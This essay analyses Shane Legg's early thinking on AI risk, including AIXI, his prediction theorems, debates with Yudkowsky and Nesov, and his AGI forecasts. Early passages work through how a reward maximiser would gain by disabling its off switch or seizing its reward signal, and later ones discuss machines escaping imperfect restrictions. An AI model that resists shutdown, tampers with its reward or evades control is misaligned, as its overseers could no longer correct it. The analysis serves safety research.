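Legg makes surprisingly little use of AIXI in the chapter. He uses it as evidence that scientists can study superintelligence, as a starting point for one of the routes, and as the source of a score for artificial evolution. In the pages on danger, he takes from it only the definition of a machine that can achieve many goals in many environments. Even that definition became less secure in 2015, when Leike and Hutter showed how much AIXI's performance depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg reports that SIAI followed the theory with interest, and that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether it could help with safety. Legg hoped his introduction to AIXI would draw others into this work, but he did not attempt it himself.

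Legg could have used the AIXI equation he already had to give "power amplifies intention" a precise meaning. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. AIXI shows this separation clearly. Rewards enter the formula as bare numbers, and the search for the best action works the same way whether the agent earns them by curing diseases or by spreading them, so great ability does not guarantee good aims.

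The same formula can express Omohundro's point about the off switch. Suppose that an agent earns a reward of 1 in every cycle for 100 cycles, but that its operators plan to switch it off after the tenth. If it lets them, it earns 10. If it gives up one cycle's reward to disable the switch and succeeds, it earns 99; if it fails, it earns 9. With a probability $s$ of success, the attempt is worth

$$99s + 9(1 - s) = 9 + 90s$$

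This exceeds 10 when $s$ is greater than 1/90, or about 1.1%. The agent only has to know about the switch and add up rewards, and it needs no feelings about being switched off.

An agent of this kind would also have reason to take over whatever sends it the rewards. Omohundro says that a chess robot designed to increase the number in its "games won" register could skip the chess and raise the number directly. He thinks a robot whose goal refers to actual games in the world would not have this fault. AIXI's goal is the incoming reward itself, so it resembles the first robot. If doing its task brings an average reward of 0.7 and controlling the signal brings 1 every time, taking control is the better plan, provided the agent doesn't lose too much reward in the process.

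However, AIXI cannot represent self-improvement or the protection of goals, which are both part of Omohundro's argument. In Hutter's model the agent and the environment exchange actions and percepts, but the agent's own program is not part of the environment. This means nothing in the world can damage or rewrite the program, and a shutdown can appear only as a stretch of zero reward. Schmidhuber, a member of Legg's dissertation committee, proposed a closer model, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Legg lists it in the chapter among the attempts at practical general intelligence. Yudkowsky had the idea that an AI might keep its goals stable by checking each change to its code with a formal proof, and his draft cites Schmidhuber for a related one.

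## Legg's case against waiting for provably safe AI

Yudkowsky and SIAI wanted to find a way to make AI safe, and prove that it worked, before anyone built a powerful AI. Legg agreed that the danger was real but thought this was the wrong plan. In 2006 he tried to show mathematically that such a proof could not exist. When that failed, he turned to the practical objection that someone would build a powerful AI before the proof was found. By 2009 he had an alternative.

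The mathematics came from Legg's doctoral research. Solomonoff's predictor learns any computable sequence, but no computer can run it, and Legg wanted to know how close a real program could come. He answered this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which became the fifth chapter of his thesis.

### A sequence to defeat any predictor

The predictors Legg studied read a string of bits and guess the next bit. Legg gives them unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong, even if nobody knows when it has reached that point.

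Legg proved that no short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, though a short program can learn some very complex ones. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, because random bits have no description much shorter than themselves. A few lines of code that check for repetition will still eventually learn it.

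Suppose a predictor guesses 0 for the first bit and then expects each bit to repeat the one before. Legg's method builds a sequence by writing down the opposite of every guess. The first bit is therefore 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next. That makes the second bit 0, and the third is 1 again. The predictor gets every bit of the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong. A programmer could add code that detects alternation, but the same method would then produce another sequence that the improved predictor gets wrong.

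This contrary sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program for generating it needs only the predictor itself and a little code to flip each guess. If $p$ is the predictor, $\omega$ the contrary sequence and $c$ the length of the extra code, then

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

Now suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits. It cannot learn $\omega$, so $\omega$ must have a complexity of more than $n$, and therefore

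$$K(p) > n - c$$

A program that can learn to predict every sequence with complexity up to a million bits must itself be about a million bits long. Letting the program give probabilities doesn't help, because the recipe for a sequence can then pick whichever bit the program assigns the lower probability, and the program will do no better than chance. Counting running time or memory as part of complexity doesn't help either, since flipping a bit takes almost no extra time or memory.

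Legg proves that powerful predictors exist by describing how one would work. It runs every program of up to $n$ bits in parallel and predicts from one whose output matches the data so far. Some of those programs stop producing output, so the predictor needs a rule for when to stop waiting for them. Legg therefore builds in one number, the count of programs that go on producing output for ever. For $n = 1{,}000$ this number takes about 1,021 bits to store, so the predictor is only slightly longer than the theorem requires. But Legg cannot write the predictor down, because no general method can find the number, for the same reason that no general method can determine which programs stop.

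### Power that nobody can prove

He then found that, beyond a certain level of power, even someone who had such a predictor could not prove that it was one.

The argument starts from a set of axioms, such as the ones mathematicians normally use, that are assumed never to lead to a false theorem. A program generates every possible proof from these axioms, one after another, until it reaches a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity $n$. It then prints that predictor and stops. The program is short because it needs only the axioms, code for checking proofs, and the number $n$.

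If the search ever succeeded, the search program would be a short description of the predictor it printed, but powerful predictors have no short descriptions. Suppose, for illustration, that the program's fixed parts, including the code for flipping guesses, total 900 bits. Legg's encoding of the number 1,000 adds about 18 bits, bringing the total to about 918, and a predictor with $n = 1{,}000$ needs more than that. So the search must run forever. Infinitely many predictors have this power, but the axioms do not yield a proof of it for any of them.

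Legg adapted this argument from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He estimated that, for reasonable choices of axioms and reference machine, the limit is around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. Adding axioms raises the limit, but by little more than their own length.

Both theorems are sound, but they apply to fewer cases than they may seem to. Legg also showed that if a computer can produce the $n$th bit of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps, from some point on, then one short, fixed predictor will learn the sequence. The predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. (This is useless in practice. After 20 bits of data, it would need about 4 trillion steps, and after 100 bits, it would need more than any computer could ever perform.) A sequence can therefore demand a complex predictor only if computing its $n$th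 bit takes at least $2^n$ steps for infinitely many $n$. It is hard to see why a machine that designs drugs or runs a company would need to predict such a sequence.

Legg concluded that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He extended this to agents, since an agent has to predict the rewards its actions will bring. In the paper's abstract he went further, writing that the result limits the power of mathematics to study "intelligent systems in general". This is too strong, because the theorem rules out only proofs that a program can learn everything up to a given complexity. Mathematicians might still be able to prove other things about the same program, including that it will never do certain things.

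### The attempt to show that Friendly AI is unprovable

In the same year Legg posted a sketch of a proof on his blog, arguing that nobody could ever prove an AI to be Friendly. According to the blogger Artir, in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* (2016), the sketch turned out not to be solid. A reader called jsevillamol, commenting on Artir's post, summarised it from the outline. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also be a proof that it is powerful, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. This is a reader's summary from ten years later, so it may simplify what Legg wrote, but it is easy to reconstruct an argument from it:

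- Nobody can prove that program $p$ is powerful.
- Anyone who proved that $p$ is powerful and safe would have proved that $p$ is powerful.
- Therefore nobody can prove that $p$ is powerful and safe.

The logic is valid if "powerful" means what it does in Legg's theorem. But the designers of a Friendly AI need to prove only that if the program is powerful, it is also safe, not that it is both powerful and safe. They can find out whether it is powerful by running it, or assume that it is. The argument does not rule out a proof of that conditional. jsevillamol made this reply and thought that such a proof would be an enormous advance.

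A program can have a provable safety property even if nobody can prove how powerful the program is. For example, it might have a complicated core and two final lines of code that replace the command "open the valve" with "do nothing". Those two lines are enough to prove that the program never issues the command, however capable the core is. But a capable core might still persuade an engineer to open the valve by hand. To rule that out, the designers would have to define harm in terms of the world outside the computer and then trace the effects of the program's outputs there. That may be impossibly hard, but not because of Gödel's theorem.

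A related objection is that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program is safe. This is true for any definition of "safe" that depends on what programs do and that some programs meet and others don't. But designers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. They can look for one that they are able to check. Similarly, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" once will stop.

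jsevillamol's best evidence came from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Researchers at MIRI had proved that certain agents, which can read each other's code and answer questions that no computer can answer, will cooperate with their own copies. These agents are more powerful than any real machine could be, so great power does not in itself prevent mathematicians from proving things about behaviour. Artir replied that it was a long way from simple agents in a simple game to a full AGI. That seems right, and it is an objection about how much work remains.

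They also discussed whether safety requires proof. jsevillamol was confident that a laptop would not burst into flames, despite having no proof. Artir answered that engineers can calculate the load on a bridge and build it to carry 50% more, but that a superintelligence might find a reason to change its own safety margins. Artir was at first pessimistic about Friendly AI in *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, but later added a note saying that they had become more optimistic.

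One reader in *Shane Legg's Thesis* praised the prediction paper and called Legg a cautious researcher who "doesn't make technical mistakes". Legg had made a technical mistake on his blog, but the theorems in his thesis do not depend on it.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky and Nesov

In the autumn of 2008, a few months after Legg's defence, Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He described realising in 2002 that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been lethal. He had once had careful arguments for pressing on at full speed, but he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. The only rule that could have saved him, he wrote, was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

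Legg replied in the comments that he understood Yudkowsky's strategy as solving Friendliness very robustly before building a powerful AGI. He called this "risky" because people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and because the solution would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so whoever waited for it would not be first.

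Another commenter suggested that the theorist need not finish first, since perhaps someone could combine one group's theory with another group's machine. Yudkowsky's answer to Legg rules this out as well. He wrote that friendliness concerns what the whole system does, so engineers can't add it to an AGI as a module. Research on Friendly AI is therefore research on AGI, with most of the possible designs rejected as unstable.

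Legg thought this supported his own argument, because SIAI was one small group among many, was attempting a harder version of the problem, and had ruled out many of the available methods. He concluded that it was unlikely to build AGI first or to affect the future. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of these people was going to switch on such a machine, Legg preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. His rule was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since he expected the outcome to depend on that machine and not on later ones.

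Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, gave the most detailed answer. He wrote that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know that the place is good. He thought a plan with only a 1% chance of success would be worth using if disaster were otherwise 99.9% certain, provided its designers knew the odds. But he objected to a team that did its best and hoped, because it would have no grounds for believing that its chance was even 1%. He argued that human morality is complicated, that no machine will come to share it by accident, and that getting it nearly right would still be fatal.

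Legg compared safety to a secret key of 150 bits. Someone who has found 100 of the bits gains nothing by finding ten more at the last minute, because the key still won't open the lock. The chance of guessing the rest improves about a thousandfold, from one in $2^{50}$ (about a quadrillion) to one in $2^{40}$ (about a trillion), but is still hopeless.

Their real disagreement is about whether partial progress on safety helps. If safety is like a key, which either fits or doesn't, Legg's rule doesn't help, because an AGI made "as safe as possible" in the time available is as deadly as any other. If it is more like car safety, where each improvement prevents some deaths, a month of work that raises the chance of survival from 10% to 15% is worth a great deal. One commenter doubted the all-or-nothing picture and expected a range of outcomes, some much better for people than others. Nobody in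 the thread had evidence either way, and there was no system to test in 2008.

The answer probably depends on how capable the machine is. Nesov assumed that any restriction would be slightly imperfect and that the machine would escape through the flaw. That is plausible for a machine far more intelligent than its builders, but much less so for one that has only just reached their level. An imperfect restriction on the less capable machine could give people more time, even if nobody had solved the larger problem. Legg's rule therefore makes most sense if people can apply it early.

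Yudkowsky also explained that by proof he meant a precise statement of what Friendliness means, a mathematical proof that the initial program has this property as long as the computer chip works properly, and a theory of what the AI will try to prove before it changes its own code. He did not expect a probability of 1. He defended this standard partly because he thought nothing lower would force people to think about the problem. Nesov wrote more simply that provability is about "knowing what you are doing".

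A better argument for proof than discipline came from Michael Wilson, research director of Bitphase AI, on a mailing list about AGI. He argued that if an AI rewrites itself many times, a small uncertainty about each rewrite grows into a large one. Suppose each new version has a 99% chance of keeping its predecessor's goals. The chance that the original goals survive is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, after 100 rewrites, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. A proof that carries over from each version to the next would avoid this. But the calculation assumes that the AI never gets better at checking its own work. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Wilson himself allowed for a fallback in which designers prove what they can and estimate the rest.

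Legg wasn't persuaded. He told Nesov that if somebody else launched the first AGI, a person fully committed to Friendly AI theory would be killed just the same. He asked for a concrete case in which Nesov would *not* want to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. Nesov replied that he had nothing against it if Legg meant stopping the deployment of that AGI and developing a Friendly AI from its design. But he said this would take a full solution, and the necessary understanding "won't appear at last minute", even with a working design available. By the end they mostly disagreed about how much time there would be.

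Yudkowsky's advice was to stop thinking about rivals, because only someone who ignores time pressure can see what the problem requires. This leaves open what happens if a rival wins. He hoped that anyone clever enough to build an AGI would soon see the danger, and called this the last thread on which humanity's fate hung. A later commenter objected that clever people differ in how much risk they will take with other people's lives, and that institutions can push them into taking more. The commenter gave the example of oil executives, who are presumably intelligent. So Yudkowsky's strategy also relied on a guess about how other people would behave, and that guess was not obviously safer than Legg's.

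Goertzel, Legg's former employer, took a position between the two. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he doubted that theory alone would produce an AGI. But he thought that if practical work produced a breakthrough, it would be very good to have people who had already thought hard about Friendliness and could advise on what to do next.

### A parent organisation for AGI teams

In August 2009, Legg turned a similar idea into a proposal in a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". He had the impression that SIAI considered AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aimed at a provably correct system, could produce anything safe. Legg described this as "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail.

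He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company and back several promising AGI teams. It would drop teams that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. Meanwhile it would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible. (DeepMind, which he co-founded the following year, may have been an attempt to do something of the kind.)

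Backing several teams raises the chance that one of them will build the first AGI. If a single team has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of five independent teams succeeds is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because teams that share a parent company and read the same papers tend to fail together. Each extra team also adds risk, because what it builds might be dangerous, and if the parent company drops the team, its members can take what they have learned to a less careful employer.

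The proposal addresses both of Legg's objections to SIAI's strategy, because safety researchers would have real designs to study and would work for the people most likely to finish first. It doesn't address the argument from Nesov, who would say that general ideas developed in the background are the hundred bits of the key.

### The answers of June 2011

Legg returned to the subject in June 2011, when an interviewer emailed questions about AI risk to various experts and published Legg's answers on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Legg was running an AGI company by then, so he had a stake in the view that one should not wait for provably safe AI, but he had held that view since at least 2008.

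When asked whether researchers should find out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg said that there was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He argued that it was hard to make a human-level AI safe when nobody agreed on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how such an AI would work. He thought researchers could usefully consider some theoretical issues in advance, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

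One reader objected that working towards a concrete understanding of AGI is not the same as trying to build one. Researchers could study a range of possible designs, establish which were safe, and explore only those. This is a good reply to the "chicken and egg" argument, but a weaker one if Legg was right that important facts about a design emerge only when someone builds it. His theorems on prediction give that view some support, because he thought they meant that work on the most general algorithms had to become experimental. But researchers can experiment on small, harmless systems without trying to be the first to build a powerful one.

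Legg's best-known answer came when the interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of *badly done* AI. He said it depended a lot on definitions. He thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that it made a big difference whether this happened within a year of something like human-level AI or within a million years. For the one-year period he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

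These numbers are therefore his probability that AI will kill everyone if somebody builds it badly. The interviewer did not ask how likely somebody was to do that. If Legg had thought there was an even chance, for example, his overall figure for that first year would have been between 2.5% and 25%. The tenfold range shows how uncertain he was. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, since a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

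He nevertheless ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said that reducing the risk required much more money than people were spending, but that money alone would not help much and might make things worse. The main obstacle was cultural. The serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people began to expect human-level AI within their own lifetimes. (His own even-odds date was 2028.)

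Legg also said that awareness of the risk was too low, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Together, these comments and proposals form one argument. Somebody will build a powerful AGI whether or not anyone has solved safety, and the first one will probably matter most. A complete theory of safe AI will take longer than building that first AGI, partly because researchers need a real design to work on. Incomplete safety work on the right design can still usefully reduce the danger. People who care about safety should therefore get close to the leading teams, prepare what they can, and act when one of them makes serious progress.

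The plan then works only if people notice serious progress early enough to finish the safety work before the danger arrives. Preparing ideas in the background shortens that work, but it doesn't help people notice the progress sooner.

Legg had some reasons to expect a warning. In 2011 he said that the people who understood a human-level AGI would probably be the ones to scale it up to something superhuman, and that it would start improving itself only later. If so, someone would have to decide whether to give the machine more computing power, and that would be a natural time to stop and check. He didn't know what would happen after that. Improvement could be very fast, or the returns on extra computing power could shrink so sharply that it stalled.

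In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, homunq expected AI to improve gradually. Homunq argued that a series of AIs with IQs of 10, 20 and 30 would be much easier to build than one with an IQ off the scale, and that researchers would learn along the way what kinds of mistakes unstable AIs make. Another reader asked how sure homunq was that there would be no sudden take-off.

On Halloween 2009, two months after the funding proposal, Legg ended a talk at Birkbeck College in London with what he called "the Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) reported the final slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. In this scenario, many research groups are working on brain-like AGI. Some get promising results and so gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which are a thousand times faster than the machines on their desks. In Wood's telling, superintelligence might then suddenly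 appear, while there is still no practical theory of Friendly AI.

In this scenario people do recognise the progress, and they respond by giving the system a bigger computer. Suppose a system's ability doubles every year, and the parent organisation raises the alarm when that ability reaches an eighth of the dangerous level. Three doublings remain, which leaves three years for safety work. If the tests show only half of the system's true ability, the alarm comes a year late and two years remain. If someone then moves the system to a computer a thousand times faster, and ability rises in proportion, ten doublings happen at once. Proportional growth is the worst case, and the diminishing returns that Legg mentioned would make the jump smaller, but even a jump of three doublings would use up all the remaining time.

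The organisation would also need a way to measure progress, and Legg had said in his chicken-and-egg answer that nobody agreed on how to measure intelligence. He meant his own measure to fill that gap. In the thesis he imagined a test that would apply it to a large sample of simulated environments. But the measure is uncomputable, and he called turning it into a workable test the central challenge for future work.

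Even a good test can give a low score to a capable system. Legg's thesis gives the example of a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He concludes that an agent has low intelligence only if no reasonable way of testing it brings out intelligent behaviour. Examiners can never try every reasonable way, so although a high score shows that an ability exists, a low one may only mean that they haven't found how to bring it out. Someone relying on tests to raise the alarm could therefore miss a capable system.

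In 2011, when an interviewer asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, Legg suggested a more informal sign. When a machine could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw sensory input, and carry its understanding over from one game to another, he said, "I think we'll be getting close." This is a reasonable sign to watch for, but people can disagree about how wide a range is "really wide" and how much understanding has to carry over, so a team under pressure to continue will find it easy to say that the machine hasn't reached the milestone.

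Legg's prediction theorems make the problem worse. If nobody can prove in advance how powerful a very general algorithm is, people will have to run it to find out. In *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Artir inferred from the theorems that the first superintelligence would probably come as a surprise to someone tinkering with an advanced program. This goes further than the theorems, which concern proofs about an extreme kind of predictor and don't rule out tests or rough forecasts. But Legg had used the same results to argue that progress would come from experiment rather than theory, and the more progress depends on experiment, the less warning people can get from theory.

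Legg's plan assumes that the breakthrough happens in a team that the parent organisation can watch. The organisation could not watch a rival's laboratory, and a panicked company or government working in secret would hide its progress. The organisation would also have trouble acting on an alarm. Slowing down its best team at every promising result would let someone less careful take the lead, and waiting until there was no doubt might leave no time for the safety work. The plan works best if progress is gradual, visible and made mostly by careful teams, and Legg's own remarks about supercomputers and arms races gave reasons to doubt all three conditions.

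## Legg's forecasts and his turn to neuroscience

Legg had settled on a date for human-level AI before he went to Lugano, and how much time his plan left for safety work depended on that date. According to TIME, he made the forecast as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and took it seriously enough to go back to university. In 2009 Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025, which fits the book's publication in 1999, though by 2023 he remembered forming the view around 2001.

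In the podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had arrived at his forecast so early. Legg answered that Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Both trends would make scalable algorithms more valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Legg said he had expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a system on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that big things would start happening then. This describes large language models very well, but he said it eleven months after ChatGPT came out. When he explained the forecast in 2009, he made the argument about computing power but not the one about data.

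### The hardware argument

Legg gave the 2009 explanation in a blog post of 7 December, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He began with a graph of the speed of the fastest supercomputers over the previous 50 years, as measured by LINPACK, a standard test that times how long a computer takes to solve a large set of equations. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that the growth could not last another decade. He expected it to continue, with speeds reaching about $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020 and $10^{20}$ before 2030, a number he called "just plain nuts".

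The first forecast was slightly early. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine of 2020, reached $4.4 \times 10^{17}$, and Frontier passed $10^{18}$ two years later. The second looks much too high on the same test, because El Capitan, the record-holder at the end of 2025, reached only $1.8 \times 10^{18}$. But neural networks don't need the high-precision arithmetic that LINPACK measures. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, which together can perform about $10^{20}$ low-precision operations per second.

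Legg also noted that a desktop PC with two high-end graphics cards could do about $10^{13}$ operations per second. He had read a paper in which such cards trained neural networks around 100 times faster than ordinary processors. When a reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, he replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. At a tenth of the frequency, each core uses a hundredth of the energy, so 100 slow cores use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times as much work. Graphics cards were moving towards many slower cores, which he thought brought them closer to the brain's way of computing. The progress in graphics cards was probably the best evidence in the post. Three years later, researchers in Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought deep learning into the mainstream.

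He concluded that computing power was unlikely to stand in the way of AGI any longer. Someone still had to find the algorithms.

### Where the algorithms would come from

In the thesis, the route to AGI closest to Legg's own research was to scale down AIXI. He had not dropped this approach by the autumn of 2009, when he included MC-AIXI in the outline of his Halloween talk at Birkbeck. This program replaces AIXI's mixture of all computable environments with a mixture of simple statistical models of recent events. It also replaces AIXI's endless search with a random sample of possible futures. Wood reports that it had learned noughts and crosses, small mazes and a simple version of Pac-Man without anyone programming in the best strategy, and that its developers were moving on to checkers and then chess.

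By the time of the December post, Legg was working under the neuroscientist Peter Dayan at the Gatsby Unit. He wrote that he had encountered far more neuroscience that year than ever before, and he saw the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". The post does not mention AIXI.

The part that impressed him most was reinforcement learning. Dayan had helped to show that the brain's dopamine system behaves much like temporal difference learning, an algorithm from computer science. The algorithm keeps a prediction $V$ of the reward to come and corrects it by the error

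$$\delta = r + V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

where $r$ is the reward that has just arrived (this version leaves out discounting). Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At first it expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. If the algorithm corrects the prediction by half of each error, the value of the light rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After many trials the juice causes no error, because the monkey expects it, and the unexpected light causes an error of 1 instead. If the juice then fails to come, the error is −1. Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern: they fire at the juice in an untrained monkey and at the light in a trained one, and they fall quiet when the juice doesn't come.

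Legg listed other features that an AGI designer might copy. The brain can switch between a model-free mode, in which it acts on stored values, and a model-based mode, in which it works out the consequences of each action. Someone might drive home out of habit, for example, but work out a new route when a road is closed. The brain also seems to generate internal rewards for cues that carry information.

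He called these features hints. For example, reinforcement learning can at least form part of a working design because the brain uses it, though people had often told Legg that it had nothing to do with AGI. He thought that the space designers have to search "contracts exponentially" as hints accumulate. If ten independent hints each rule out half of the remaining designs, only about a thousandth are left.

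The arithmetic is right, but it describes a search for the brain's own design. An engineer wants any design that works, and the hints may rule out easier ones. Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers over the previous year and got one new idea from them, but nothing in them had seemed distinctly relevant to AGI.

The cortex was a much harder problem, and Legg guessed that neuroscientists studying it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. Researchers would soon have detailed wiring diagrams, but he thought these would explain little without a way to watch the cortex at work. He expected machine learning to supply a substitute for the cortex within ten years. His leading candidate was the deep belief network, a neural network with many layers that learns, one layer at a time, to generate data like the examples it has seen.

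By the end of 2009, Legg wanted to take the reinforcement learning from the brain and the model of the world from machine learning. He now wanted to understand the brain's principles, whereas in the brain simulation he had described in his thesis, researchers could copy the tissue without understanding it. In March 2010 he argued at the Oxford Martin School that the brain's architecture "provides useful design insights" for AGI, and he was planning a long paper on the subject with colleagues at the Gatsby Unit.

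Legg's turn to neuroscience was a smaller change than it looks, because he kept the basic structure of AIXI and looked to the brain for the components. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a search for reward. Legg's brain-inspired design also has a predictor, corresponding to the cortex, and a system that learns from reward. In 2023 he told Patel that language models fitted the thesis well because they are extremely good sequence predictors, and that going from such a predictor to a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step". He also compared a model's weights to the synapses of the cortex, and said that current models still lacked anything like the hippocampus, which lets people remember a name the day after hearing it once.

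### A narrow range

Until 2009 Legg's forecast was a single year. When he tried to quantify it, his most likely year (the mode) was 2025, and his probability-weighted average (the mean) was 2028. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

He later described the forecast as a log-normal curve, which suits waiting times because it cannot go below zero and has a long tail on the late side. The wait is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait, counted in years from 2010, then

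$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2} = 15, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} = 18$$

Dividing the mean wait by the mode gives $e^{3\sigma^2/2} = 1.2$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.35. The median wait, $e^{\mu}$, is then about 17 years, which puts the median date near 2027. Excluding 5% of the probability at each end leaves a range of about 2019 to 2040, which starts and ends later than Legg's. But he may have meant the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability, which on this curve is 2018 to about 2037, within a year or two of his at both ends.

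The numbers are therefore consistent, but that doesn't justify so much confidence. In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, asked whether most people as clever and well informed as Legg would give similar dates. If they wouldn't, Shulman wrote, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could put a 90% probability on the years 2018 to 2036.

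Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which he found shaky and speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". When Shulman asked how much cognitive science he knew, Legg said he didn't know a lot.

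Shulman had the better argument. If only people who share your main assumptions count as informed, their agreement is weak evidence that the assumptions are right. Other people with an interest in the subject were far less confident. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, records a survey from a 2011 conference on machine intelligence run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, while Legg's curve leaves a probability of less than 1% for the years after 2050.

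In a June 2011 interview, Legg gave a much wider forecast than he had in 2009. Asked for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. These answers put 80% of the probability between 2018 and 2050. In 2009 he had put 90% in the shorter period from 2018 to 2036, so no single probability distribution fits both forecasts.

The June dates fit a log-normal curve of their own. They are 8, 18 and 40 years from 2010, and each figure is about 2.2 times the one before, which matches the constant ratio a log-normal requires. On the earlier curve the ratio is less than 1.6.

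| Forecast | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Mode | Mean | Chance of arrival after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 | 2025 | 2028 | 0.7% |
| June 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | 2022 | 2032 | 10% |

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing "crazy" such as a nuclear war happened. The interview question had also ruled out wars and disasters, so that condition cannot explain the later tail. He may have arrived at the wider range, which was easier to defend, by remembering 2028 as the middle of his forecast and estimating the outer dates intuitively.

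### The Halloween scenario against the record

Five weeks before the December post, Legg had presented the same expectations as a warning. Wood, who chaired the Birkbeck talk, counted an audience of 50 and thought that the last of the 43 slides, the Halloween Scenario, deserved a lot of attention. It rests on three assumptions about the early 2020s:

1. Desktop computers capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second are widely available.
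2. Researchers have powerful algorithms of the deep belief network kind.
3. Scientists understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, and that some would get good enough results to gain access to supercomputers capable of $10^{18}$ operations per second. He warned that by then there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

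The desktop forecast came close. Nvidia's best gaming card of 2022 could perform about $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second in the standard arithmetic that Legg had used for his PC, a twelfth of what he predicted. In eight-bit arithmetic, which is often good enough for running a neural network, the card reached more than half the predicted speed.

Legg correctly predicted that neural networks with many layers would become powerful, but he expected them to be deep belief networks, which hardly anyone used by the early 2020s. By then, researchers had found that they could train all the layers at once if they had enough data and fast enough chips, and the leading systems used the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers that generate text nevertheless do something like the job Legg wanted a substitute cortex to do.

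Legg's neuroscience forecasts are harder to judge. At the talk he reported that researchers could now switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off in genetically modified mice, and that those he asked expected to understand the system well before 2020. Temporal difference learning was still the leading account of dopamine in the early 2020s, so "fairly well understood" is defensible. But in 2022 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, published mouse experiments that it argued temporal difference learning could not explain. In the December post Legg also expected the brain's particular version of the algorithm to become clear "in the next year or so", but it did not. This mattered little to AI, because the companies that built language models got most of their systems' abilities from predicting text and added reinforcement learning afterwards.

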